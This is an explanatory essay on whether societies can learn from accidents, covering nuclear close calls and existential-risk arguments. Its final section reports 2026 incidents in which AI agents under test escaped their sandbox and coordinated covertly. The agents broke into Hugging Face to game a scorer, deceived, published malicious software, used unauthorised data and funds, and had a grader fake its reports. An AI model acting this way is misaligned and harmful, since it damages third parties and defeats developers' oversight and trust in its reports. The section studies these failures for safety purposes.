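La Porte and Consolini studied organisations that were already succeeding, so their work could not show that these organisations' practices caused the success. NASA before Challenger also had backups, formal reviews and highly trained staff. Researchers would need to compare similar organisations with good and bad records to find out which practices matter.

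A company with a good record can still have a disaster, as PG&E did in 2018 when a worn hook broke on an old transmission line and started a fire that killed 85 people. The researchers had studied how the company kept electricity flowing. That is different from keeping people safe, because a line can carry power dependably for decades while its hooks wear through.

Dulac and colleagues also criticise the definition. Karlene Roberts, one of the high-reliability researchers, counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. Almost any organisation meets this standard. If a disaster is possible at any second, there are about 31.5 million opportunities for one each year, so even an organisation that had a disaster every day would have avoided more than 31 million.

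Their main objection is that these systems were neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake. In peacetime an aircraft carrier can delay its flights or send them elsewhere. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that the staff had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". NASA did not have that knowledge of the shuttle, which at any time was flying with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems. If this is right, the success of air traffic control supports Perrow's advice to loosen the coupling in systems, but it is little evidence of how to manage a system that stays tightly coupled.

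### Sagan's test with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He chose a case where Perrow's theory should have done badly, because leaders cared intensely about preventing an accident, the armed forces had money and strict discipline, and there had been no accidental war or nuclear explosion.

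Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. He also set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty equipment sounded the wrong alarm, the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. *Nuclear close calls* reports that the pilots believed a war was starting, because they had been told there would be no practice alerts. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

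Three days later, operators of a radar watching Cuba reported a missile on its way to Florida. A satellite had appeared over the horizon while someone was running a training tape of an attack, and the operators confused the two. Officers realised the report was a mistake when nothing exploded. Each event was harmless alone, but together they produced the kind of unexpected interaction Perrow described.

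In Sagan's most troubling example, a safeguard could have made an accident look like a Soviet attack. From 1961, the United States kept armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. One regularly circled the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, to report whether the base still existed if the radar went silent. In January 1968 that bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away. The ordinary explosives in its four nuclear bombs went off and scattered plutonium (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, 2016), but there was no nuclear explosion. If the bomber had hit the base and set off a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost the radar and its backup at the same moment, as they would in a Soviet attack. Arms Control Wonk (2009) discusses Thule as an example of what Sagan called the problem of redundancy.

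The flights ended the day after the crash, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. But the Air Force had kept some of the patrols going after a similar accident two years earlier, when another armed bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain and spread plutonium around the village of Palomares.

### Four obstacles to learning

Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's view better. He also explained why even a rich and disciplined organisation learns less than it should from its close calls, and each of his reasons also applies to civilian accidents.

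The causes of failures are often ambiguous. Hudson Institute's *Decision Time* cites what Sagan called the "catch 22 of close calls": a false alarm that someone catches may show that the system works, or that it nearly failed. NASA had the same difficulty with its O-rings. Politics also affects which explanation an organisation accepts. Leaders prefer one that protects them, which is why Soviet officials blamed Chernobyl's operators. Lower-level staff may hide or falsify what happened, as they did at Chubu Electric. Secrecy also keeps lessons from people who need them. Chernobyl's staff did not know what had caused the accident at Leningrad, and Sagan, in *The limits of safety*, found that crashes of bombers carrying nuclear weapons were missing from the official histories.

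Organisations can reduce some of these obstacles, as American aviation did with confidential reporting. A secret military organisation would find that harder to copy. Sagan chose nuclear weapons as a hard test for Perrow's theory, but because of this secrecy they may be less suited to learning from error than that choice suggests.

La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had turned the two theories into rivals. La Porte's group, he said, had only described how certain organisations worked and had never promised that accidents could always be prevented. This correction is fair, but it leaves the high-reliability researchers with a more modest claim.

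The absence of an accidental war does not settle the matter either. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of an accidental war were the same every year, 77 years without one would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance was below about 4 percent a year. Sagan's close calls are more informative, because investigators can examine what kept each one from becoming a disaster. At Thule it was partly the design of the bombs, which made a nuclear explosion unlikely in a crash, and at Volk Field it was a man in a car.

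### Where the views really part

Nobody in this dispute objects to learning from small errors. Perrow agrees that governments and companies can always do more through regulation, design and training. He and Wildavsky distrust safeguards that add complexity, and much of the evidence supports them, including the Fermi reactor and the bomber at Thule. Separating or simplifying systems has a better record. At Fukushima, the one generator that survived helped save two reactors that stood apart from the rest.

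The three views differ on whether disasters can be foreseen. Warnings preceded Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima, Bhopal and both shuttle accidents, which is evidence that such events can be foreseen. But hindsight makes the important warning easy to pick out. Perrow points out that when investigators find conditions A and B at an accident, nobody checks the plants that had A and B and no accident. The best evidence for foresight is therefore a document like the 1978 Babcock & Wilcox memorandum, which correctly described the danger before the accident at Three Mile Island.

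They also differ over how long an organisation can stay vigilant. Unplanned outages at American reactors fell by about half after 1979, and flying became much safer. Yet NASA lost Columbia 17 years after Challenger, and a company hid corrosion at the Davis-Besse reactor from a regulator that had supposedly been reformed after the 1979 accident. The improvements show how ordinary operators handle ordinary faults. An industry's average performance is a reasonable measure of its safety when an accident kills a few people, but the worst operator matters more when one accident could make a region uninhabitable, which makes Perrow's pessimism harder to dismiss.

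Wildavsky and Perrow disagree most about what to compare a dangerous system with. Wildavsky asked whether nuclear power was less safe than the other energy people would actually pay for. By Blandford and May's rough death rates, nuclear power is far safer than gas or coal, which is a strong argument for keeping reactors that gas or coal would otherwise replace. Perrow gave extra weight to accidents that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas. We cannot tell from death rates whether he was right, and the nuclear record is too short to show how often such accidents will happen.

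## The argument from irreversible failure

Wildavsky and Perrow were arguing about accidents that a society could survive and investigate. Other writers have considered technologies for which a single failure could end the society that would have to learn from it. They argue that people must make such a technology safe before it first fails. This argument developed over about half a century, and one of the first people to make it was a physicist who wanted more nuclear power.

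### Häfele on what reactor tests can prove

In *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973), Wolf Häfele tried to understand why the public had turned against nuclear energy. He had worked for years on reactor design in West Germany. He thought the opponents were wrong but had noticed a real problem.

Häfele distinguished two kinds of ignorance. Engineers may not fully know the laws of nature that govern a machine, and research can in principle remedy that. They also never know every detail of a particular machine and its surroundings. Newton's laws apply to every falling apple, but predicting where one apple will land requires measuring where it starts and how it is moving, and no measurement is complete. Extra safeguards can make the chance of failure arbitrarily small, but never zero. Häfele called the remaining chance the "residual risk".

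Engineers usually deal with the second kind of ignorance by trial and error. Häfele considered this unacceptable for reactors because the consequences of an error would reach too far. "Every country is too small for that," he wrote, adding that eventually even the globe would be too small.

Reactor engineers test the pressure vessel, the control rods and the pumps separately. They can draw conclusions about the whole plant from these tests only if they already know how the parts will affect each other. They can test larger units instead, but the larger the unit, the less the result applies to anything else. A test of an entire plant shows only that that plant worked at one time and place. Downer later made a similar point about airliners, though millions of flights can make up for the limits of testing them.

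Häfele called this situation "hypotheticality". People have to argue about events they cannot risk observing, so neither side can prove its case, and he thought this explained the unreal tone of the debate over reactors. He suggested comparing each risk with those of ordinary life and of the alternatives. For example, American regulators were limiting the public's exposure from a plant to 5 millirem of radiation a year, compared with about 120 from natural sources. He also trusted formal licensing hearings, in which repeated rounds of argument would take the place of repeated trials, and engineers would have to answer their opponents about a specific design by a deadline.

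Hearings are a weak substitute for trial and error because, although they can expose gaps in reasoning, they cannot supply facts that none of the participants know. Regulators licensed Three Mile Island without classing its relief valve as safety-related, and reviewers failed for years to detect that Chubu Electric's earthquake data was false.

Häfele was also too pessimistic about what a country could survive. One reactor at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima have since melted down or exploded. The harm was terrible in places, but engineers could still modify other reactors afterwards.

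### Jonas on steps too large to correct

In *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology had changed the basis of ethics. His 1979 book *The Imperative of Responsibility* contrasts technology with evolution, which works in tiny steps and never risks everything at once, so it can survive countless errors and keep the few successes. Technology, he argued, compresses those steps into a few colossal ones. Errors are still inevitable, but they are no longer small, and there may not be enough time to correct them.

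Evolution is safe in this sense only for life as a whole. By one estimate, 99 percent of species that ever lived are extinct. Trial and error in nature works by discarding most of the trials, so it does not protect individual species.

Jonas's second reason was that technologies acquire their own momentum. People choose freely whether to take the first step, but each step commits them further, so corrections become harder. In the vinyl chloride industry, corrections had already become hard by the mid-1970s.

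Jonas then asked what anyone may gamble with. Almost every action puts other people's interests at some risk, so forbidding all such risks would make life impossible. A political leader may even risk the nation's existence in a war, but only to prevent something terrible, never to gain something splendid. The leader can also assume that humanity will continue if the nation is destroyed, but nobody can assume that about a technology that threatens everyone. Future generations also cannot consent to the bet. Jonas concluded that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never be a stake, in the translation quoted in *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books.

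In practice this meant giving more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones when the stakes were that high. Jonas limited the rule to serious, well-founded dangers. But the rule gives no guidance when both acting and not acting are dangerous. Suppose that developing a new kind of vaccine could lead to a catastrophic accident, while not developing it could leave people defenceless against a catastrophic disease. Choosing between them requires comparing the probabilities of the two catastrophes, which Jonas wanted to avoid.

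### Bostrom and Ord on existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual modern form in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would end all intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently destroy most of its potential. This includes outcomes in which people survive but have no prospect of recovering what they lost.

Bostrom listed Chernobyl and Bhopal with earthquakes, plagues and world wars as hazards that people had learned to manage by trial and error. He argued that existential risks were different because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". People would have to foresee new threats and pay to prevent them before anything went wrong. He expected them to do too little, partly because everyone benefits from the protection whether or not they help pay for it.

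In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) argues that the danger is growing because humanity's power to destroy itself has increased much faster than its wisdom, which he considers unsustainable. He writes that existential risks "require foresight rather than trial and error", and that institutions have to prevent such a catastrophe for all of the future, because humanity could not recover from even one.

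Ord's main example is an incident in the Cuban missile crisis, which took place between the two false alarms Sagan described. On 27 October 1962 an American warship dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The crew had no radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. Some had fainted from heat and carbon dioxide. In Ord's account, the captain ordered them to prepare a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the political officer agreed. On the three other submarines sent to Cuba, the agreement of those two officers would have been enough to fire it. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused.

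Ord acknowledges that nobody knows what would have happened without Arkhipov. The captain might have changed his mind, and a nuclear war might have left enough survivors to rebuild. The episode is better evidence of how close the two countries came to a nuclear strike than of how close humanity came to extinction.

Learning can also fail after disasters that many people survive. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), Ord said that humanity mostly learns through trial and error, but that this only works while people still feel the pain of what happened. He did not think COVID-19 plausibly threatened humanity's existence. Kletz had similarly said that chemical companies tended to forget an accident within about ten years.

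### The argument in four steps

The four writers emphasise different things, but their shared argument is roughly this:

1. Learning from an error requires survivors who are able to correct it.
2. Some failures would leave no such survivors.
3. Some technologies could fail in that way.
4. Therefore people have to make those technologies safe before the first such failure.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, and critics generally don't dispute it. The second is plausible as long as "irreversible" is reserved for the most extreme failures and doesn't cover every death or polluted river. James Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, doesn't deny the second premise, but he distrusts its sharp distinction between final disasters and all others. That distinction owes much to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of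 people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than that between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1 percent could still have descendants. Burton worries that this way of thinking makes a catastrophe look like a single event that either happens or doesn't, and distracts from the process that leads up to it.

The third premise attracts the most criticism. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Fodor's *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (2020) disputes that figure, focusing on artificial intelligence and pandemics, which account for most of it. Washington Legal Foundation's *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020) argues that nobody has the facts to give such a number with confidence.

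The premise does not depend on the number, because it is only that some technologies could fail in this way. Somebody who rejects one in six as invented precision still has to decide whether the chance is worth worrying about. Bostrom answered that if people do not know whether something is safe, it is risky for the purpose of making decisions, even if it later turns out to have been harmless. But a government deciding how much to spend needs at least a rough estimate of the risk, so the criticism of the number matters more for policy than for the argument.

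The conclusion is about when a technology has to be safe, not how people should make it safe, so they might still do it by learning from smaller failures. To exclude that, the argument needs the further premise that smaller failures will be too few or too different for people to learn enough from them in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares assume something like this about advanced AI. An engineer who expects to learn enough from smaller failures can accept all three stated premises and deny this one. Wildavsky's objection is different, because he doubted that people could make something new safe by thinking about it in advance.

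### A worked illustration

Suppose, using invented figures, that a society faces a constant 10 percent chance of final failure each decade. Its chance of lasting ten decades is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, and its chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. If the risk instead starts at 10 percent and halves every decade, the society has about an 81 percent chance of lasting ten decades and almost the same chance of lasting forever. A society can therefore survive a fairly high risk if it falls quickly, while a much lower constant risk eventually proves fatal. This is why Ord calls the present situation unsustainable.

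Whether the risk falls depends on which failures people can learn from. Suppose there are on average r recoverable failures for every final one, and they come in random order. The chance that the first serious failure is final is then 1/(r + 1), or 10 percent if r is 9.

The table covers up to ten serious failures in such a society, under two assumptions. In one version, the society learns nothing useful. In the other, it learns enough from each recoverable failure to halve the chance that the next one will be final.

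| Recoverable failures for each final one (r) | Chance that the first is final | Chance of a final failure within ten, if lessons do not carry over | Same chance, if each lesson halves the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% | 71% |
| 9 | 10% | 65% | 19% |
| 99 | 1% | 10% | 2% |

Trial and error does well, even against a danger that could end everything, when recoverable failures greatly outnumber final ones and their lessons apply to the final ones. If r, the ratio of recoverable to final failures, is 1, even very good learning usually comes too late. Most of the practical dispute is therefore about the value of r for a particular technology and whether the lessons of its small failures apply to its largest one.

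### What a clean record shows

The historical record contains no failure that ended humanity. This would be true however dangerous the past had been, because nobody would be left to read a record that contained one. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow", and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of disasters that would have prevented them from existing.

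The best-known reason to doubt that the anthropic shadow biases estimates of risk is the philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could never have observed being dead, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. In the same way, survival is more likely if the risk was low, so surviving is some evidence that the risk was low. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has also argued against the idea that the anthropic shadow biases these estimates.

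The disagreement is over whether survivors can count their own survival as evidence about the risk. If they can, they should ask how likely survival was under each theory of the risk. If they can't, they may compare only histories that have survivors, and none of those includes a disaster that killed everyone.

For recent technology, the firing-squad view seems right. Someone alive in 1945 could have calculated the chance of reaching 2026 under different theories of nuclear risk, then waited to see. Suppose this person thought the chance of a final nuclear war was equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent per decade. The chance of lasting eight decades is about 92 percent at the lower risk and about 43 percent at the higher one. Having survived, the person should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50 percent to about 68 percent.

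If the defenders of the anthropic shadow are right, that confidence should stay at 50 percent. The gap between 50 and 68 percent is not large, so a clean record of this length is weak evidence whichever view is right.

The observer problem matters more for long records. Ord gives humanity's age as about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. By the same rule that applies to reactor-years, surviving natural dangers for that long implies with 95 percent confidence that their chance of causing extinction is less than about 0.15 percent per century. Anyone troubled by the anthropic shadow will want other evidence for that figure, such as how long other species have lasted.

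People can also learn about disasters that no one would survive by studying smaller events. Bostrom points out that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate how often large ones will occur, but that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

### Whether smaller failures give enough warning

Nearly every major accident in the nuclear, chemical and space industries had precursors, so it would be surprising if a worldwide disaster had none. This is the best reason for thinking that trial and error might still work. Burton's criticism supports it too, because accident investigators already study the process that leads to a disaster.

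Babcock & Wilcox had an accurate account of the danger a year before Three Mile Island, and NASA had 14 flights with damaged seals before it lost Challenger, but the thorough reforms came after the accidents. An industry that learns mainly from its disasters is badly prepared for a disaster that leaves no chance to learn, even if it receives many warnings.

People may also learn the wrong lesson from small failures. After Three Mile Island, the typical nuclear accident cost less, but the worst ones did not. Mirror bacteria could be a more extreme case. If one kind escaped and died out because it could not feed itself, biologists would learn little about a kind that could feed itself, and they might feel safer. r could be very low for mirror bacteria, because the first organism able to spread might be impossible to stop.

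For accidental nuclear war, r is probably higher, since there have been many false alarms and no war. But secrecy has slowed learning from them. Details of the B-59 incident became public only decades later, so for most of the Cold War few people could have used them to change anything.

### Precautions that are also hard to undo

The argument puts avoiding a final failure above almost everything else, but avoiding it can also cause permanent losses. Lifting a ban on a medicine does not bring back the people who died because they couldn't get it. Bostrom's own definition strengthens this objection, because it includes a future in which people survive but can never develop further. Under that definition, permanently stopping all dangerous technology might itself be the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

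A second worry is that enforcing a ban on a technology everywhere may require watching every laboratory. Bostrom wrote that respect for national sovereignty was not a legitimate excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. But a world authority strong enough to override every government could become tyrannical, and no outside power could remove it. Ord counts being locked into such a world, "with no way back", as an existential catastrophe.

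The usual reply is that a delay is easier to reverse than an extinction. This is often true, as with the pause on recombinant DNA, but a delay can unintentionally become permanent if skilled people leave the field.

The second worry can be answered more specifically, because precautions differ greatly in how much power they require. A few funders who refuse to pay for mirror bacteria create no new authority and can change their minds next year. Worldwide surveillance of laboratories would be much harder to dismantle. A narrow restriction with an expiry date therefore has an advantage even over a slightly more effective one that is broad and open-ended. But the mild measures are least adequate in the case that worries people most, where one determined laboratory could do all the damage.

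It also matters who decides that a danger is serious enough. *Democratising Risk*, a chapter on how researchers study existential risk, asks them to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly and to make their judgements more democratic. Wider participation would give more people a chance to object to a precaution that had gone wrong, though it would not by itself make the forecasts more accurate.

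### How much precaution is enough

No safeguard reduces the risk to zero, so "safe before the first failure" is not a standard. Häfele took up the engineer Chauncey Starr's question about reactors, "How safe is 'safe enough'?", and thought it could be answered only by comparison.

Jonas refused to weigh an infinite loss against finite gains because he thought the two could not be compared. Taken literally, that would forbid anything with the slightest chance of ending humanity, including some efforts to protect it. Bostrom was more careful. He thought decisions should follow the best current estimate of the risk, and warned that stronger versions of the precautionary principle, such as rules about who has the burden of proof, can easily become too simple.

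People who accept every step of the argument from irreversible failure, and agree on the estimates, can still disagree about whether a precaution is worthwhile, because they may differ on whether to count future generations. In a hypothetical case, a precaution lowers the chance of human extinction from 0.3 to 0.2 percent but delays by ten years a medicine that would save a million lives a year. The delay leads to 10 million deaths. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the precaution saves 8 million lives on average (0.1 percent of 8 billion), so it is not quite worthwhile. If one future generation of the same size counts equally, the expected saving doubles to 16 million lives, and the precaution is clearly worthwhile.

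Häfele compared a power plant's radiation with the natural background. The same method would at least give a sense of scale for extinction risk, where the natural background is probably below 0.15 percent a century. A technology that added a 1 percent chance of extinction per century would then be at least six times as dangerous as all natural causes together. But nobody can measure that 1 percent by experiment, so the comparison helps only if there is some reason to trust the estimate.

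### Foresight without experience

If trial and error is unavailable, people have to rely on prediction, and their record at predicting new technology is poor. Jonas admitted that long-range forecasts would always need more knowledge than anyone had, because society and nature are too complicated, people are too surprising, and nobody can work out future inventions in advance. He thought knowing what was possible was enough to find the right moral principles, but conceded that knowing only this was a serious weakness when politicians had to apply those principles, because they could always pick the forecast that suited them.

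Physicists' predictions about nuclear tests have been both right and wrong. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. In March 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that they expected to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Both calculations came from very able physicists working with well-tested theories, and nobody could have told beforehand which one to trust.

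Predictions are more reliable where the physics is settled. Even the Washington Legal Foundation accepts that predicting the Sun will swallow the Earth is respectable, although nobody will be alive to confirm it. Predictions are least reliable where the outcome depends on how people behave or on what an organism does once it gets into the environment.

Poor foresight makes promises of safety as doubtful as predictions of disaster. TEPCO's managers were also making a forecast when they left the sea wall as it was. If neither side can predict well, it is sensible to rely less on prediction by taking small steps and containing each one, as biologists did with weakened gut bacteria. People can then keep learning by trial and error.

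Some technologies may be impossible to introduce in small steps, so people have to choose between going without them and taking the risk. People also have to identify these technologies in advance, which takes foresight. In 1973 Häfele thought that nuclear reactors were too dangerous for trial and error, but in 2002 Bostrom wrote that reactors had no chance of destroying the planet.

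## AI agent incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task on its own, for example by writing and running programs. Nobody was hurt, and the companies regained control. By mid-October, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic had disclosed more than twenty cases of agents doing things nobody had authorised. These cases give some early evidence on whether people will learn enough from smaller AI failures before an irreversible one happens, a question that divides those who fear such a failure from their critics.

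### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several models could hack, using 898 practice problems. The models ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the problems, and some were impossible. Agents stuck on these problems rarely gave up. They found a way to leave each other messages, then a way onto the internet, and looked for ways to cheat.

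METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that the agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but expected an automatic scorer to check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and took part anyway, while a few refused.

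Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI led its staff to identify who was responsible, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

### Warnings in May and June

The agents' first message dates from 12 May. Later that month, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents brought down the software they used to communicate. The security team closed one of the agents' routes and rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the board. Testing then resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the board or understand its significance. Agents had set up another board by 8 July.

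The 1977 warning from Davis-Besse also failed to reach the people who needed it, but it had to pass between organisations, whereas this one only had to travel within OpenAI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, even has a section on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. Restarting the tests also resembled the Comet's return to service in 1954, when engineers had fixed several faults but not the one that caused the crashes.

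METR was already collecting precursors in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists cases where agents knowingly went beyond their tasks, including 25 that also involved deception. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased its records, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case, if companies applied it. OpenAI did monitor agents' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in the tests that led to the break-in. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

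### How Anthropic changed its explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Within three days it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. OpenAI's warning led Anthropic to find its own failures far faster than news of the stuck valve spread among nuclear plants.

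The tests should have had no internet connection, and the models were told they had none, but a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left one open. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions). In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blamed two faults in the models: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

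In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers reran it from different points in the record with clearer evidence that the outside world was real, but this made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. AI accidents are unusually easy to study in this respect, since nobody can rerun the last minute at Chernobyl with one instrument reading changed.

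The open connection was also only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

International experts took six years to correct their account of Chernobyl, while Anthropic took about six weeks to correct its own. The new account is less reassuring in another way, because Anthropic had already described milder forms of both faults in its reports on earlier models, much as NASA had recorded smaller burns on its O-rings before the Challenger disaster. Anthropic could not find a single root cause.

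### Who investigated

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. There were so many records, and they were so long, that the three left much of the reading to AI systems, which they described as often unreliable. By comparison, the Kemeny Commission on Three Mile Island had about six months and could summon witnesses.

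OpenAI also decided what METR could examine. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded the company's investigation and reforms. METR could therefore explain why the agents attacked, but only OpenAI has explained why its staff did not act sooner. Organisational failures of that kind were central to the Kemeny Commission's findings.

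METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report lost nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about the text. An investigator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

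METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or review the findings, according to The Decoder. State governments have stronger powers. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reported that 15 states had demanded OpenAI preserve evidence, and in November California sued the company. A court can compel evidence, but its job is to decide who is liable. Air crash investigators, by contrast, avoid assigning blame because people who fear punishment tell them less.

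### What OpenAI changed and what happened next

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks (The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company isolated its test systems more thoroughly and began to require monitoring of the kinds of test that had gone wrong. Staff are now expected to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

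OpenAI is also rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that in July the company had dissolved the team responsible for that document.

Disclosure came more slowly than the technical changes. In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language coding forum, where researchers had traced more than 15,000 edits going back to mid-May. OpenAI had known for weeks, and said the case was similar to ones it had already shared (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). NASA had similarly compared new damage with damage it had already accepted. Even if a repeat reveals nothing new about how a fault works, it shows how common the fault is.

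Later that month OpenAI began publishing individual reports and introduced an internal process for staff to report safety issues (Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October it had described 19 cases (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. Both agents had questioned in their written reasoning whether this was ethical.

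Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, too early to be evidence that the reforms failed. The latest happened on 6 October, after many of the reforms, when a model that OpenAI was using to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

OpenAI often takes months to discover incidents, so the small number of recent cases is not evidence of success either. Suppose 12 incidents happen every month, and the company discovers a quarter of them within a month and three-quarters within four months. In mid-October, its list would include nine incidents from June and three from September. Incidents would appear to have fallen by two-thirds, although the monthly number had not changed. Better monitoring should shorten the delay, but it could also raise the count even as the agents' behaviour improves.

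### Laws that mostly apply after serious harm

The day after OpenAI's first disclosure, Kahn and Forlini asked in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) whether the incident would finally bring AI safety regulation. Some states had already acted. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

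Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like these. The California definition mainly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A prosecutor might argue that the break-in met that test, but OpenAI could plausibly argue otherwise.

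Europe's code of practice has a similar gap. Companies report to officials rather than the public, and have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Hugging Face break-in fits the first category far better than the German forum incident fits either one.

American chemical plants must investigate serious near misses, which is a broader duty. A similar rule for AI would need some agreement about what an agent could have done next, which is harder to judge than where a toxic gas would have gone. Lawmakers could avoid some of that difficulty by listing events that always count as near misses, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission or tampering with its own records.

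### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have since given outside evaluators longer access. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR employees would have access much like its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

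These evaluators may notice a warning like the one in May, which nobody could do in a six-day visit after the event. But they do not work for an agency that can order a shutdown, as the resident inspectors at American reactors do. They depend on managers to listen and on outsiders to read what they publish. Even resident inspectors did not stop a company from hiding corrosion at Davis-Besse.

### Whether alignment has to work on the first attempt

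Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think these reforms miss the main danger. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that engineers can retrain or delete a badly behaved model only until it is able to stop them. By then the engineers' methods must already work, because a hostile system would not allow a second attempt. Engineers can practise only on weaker systems, and they cannot know which differences from the stronger one will matter. The book compares this with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch.

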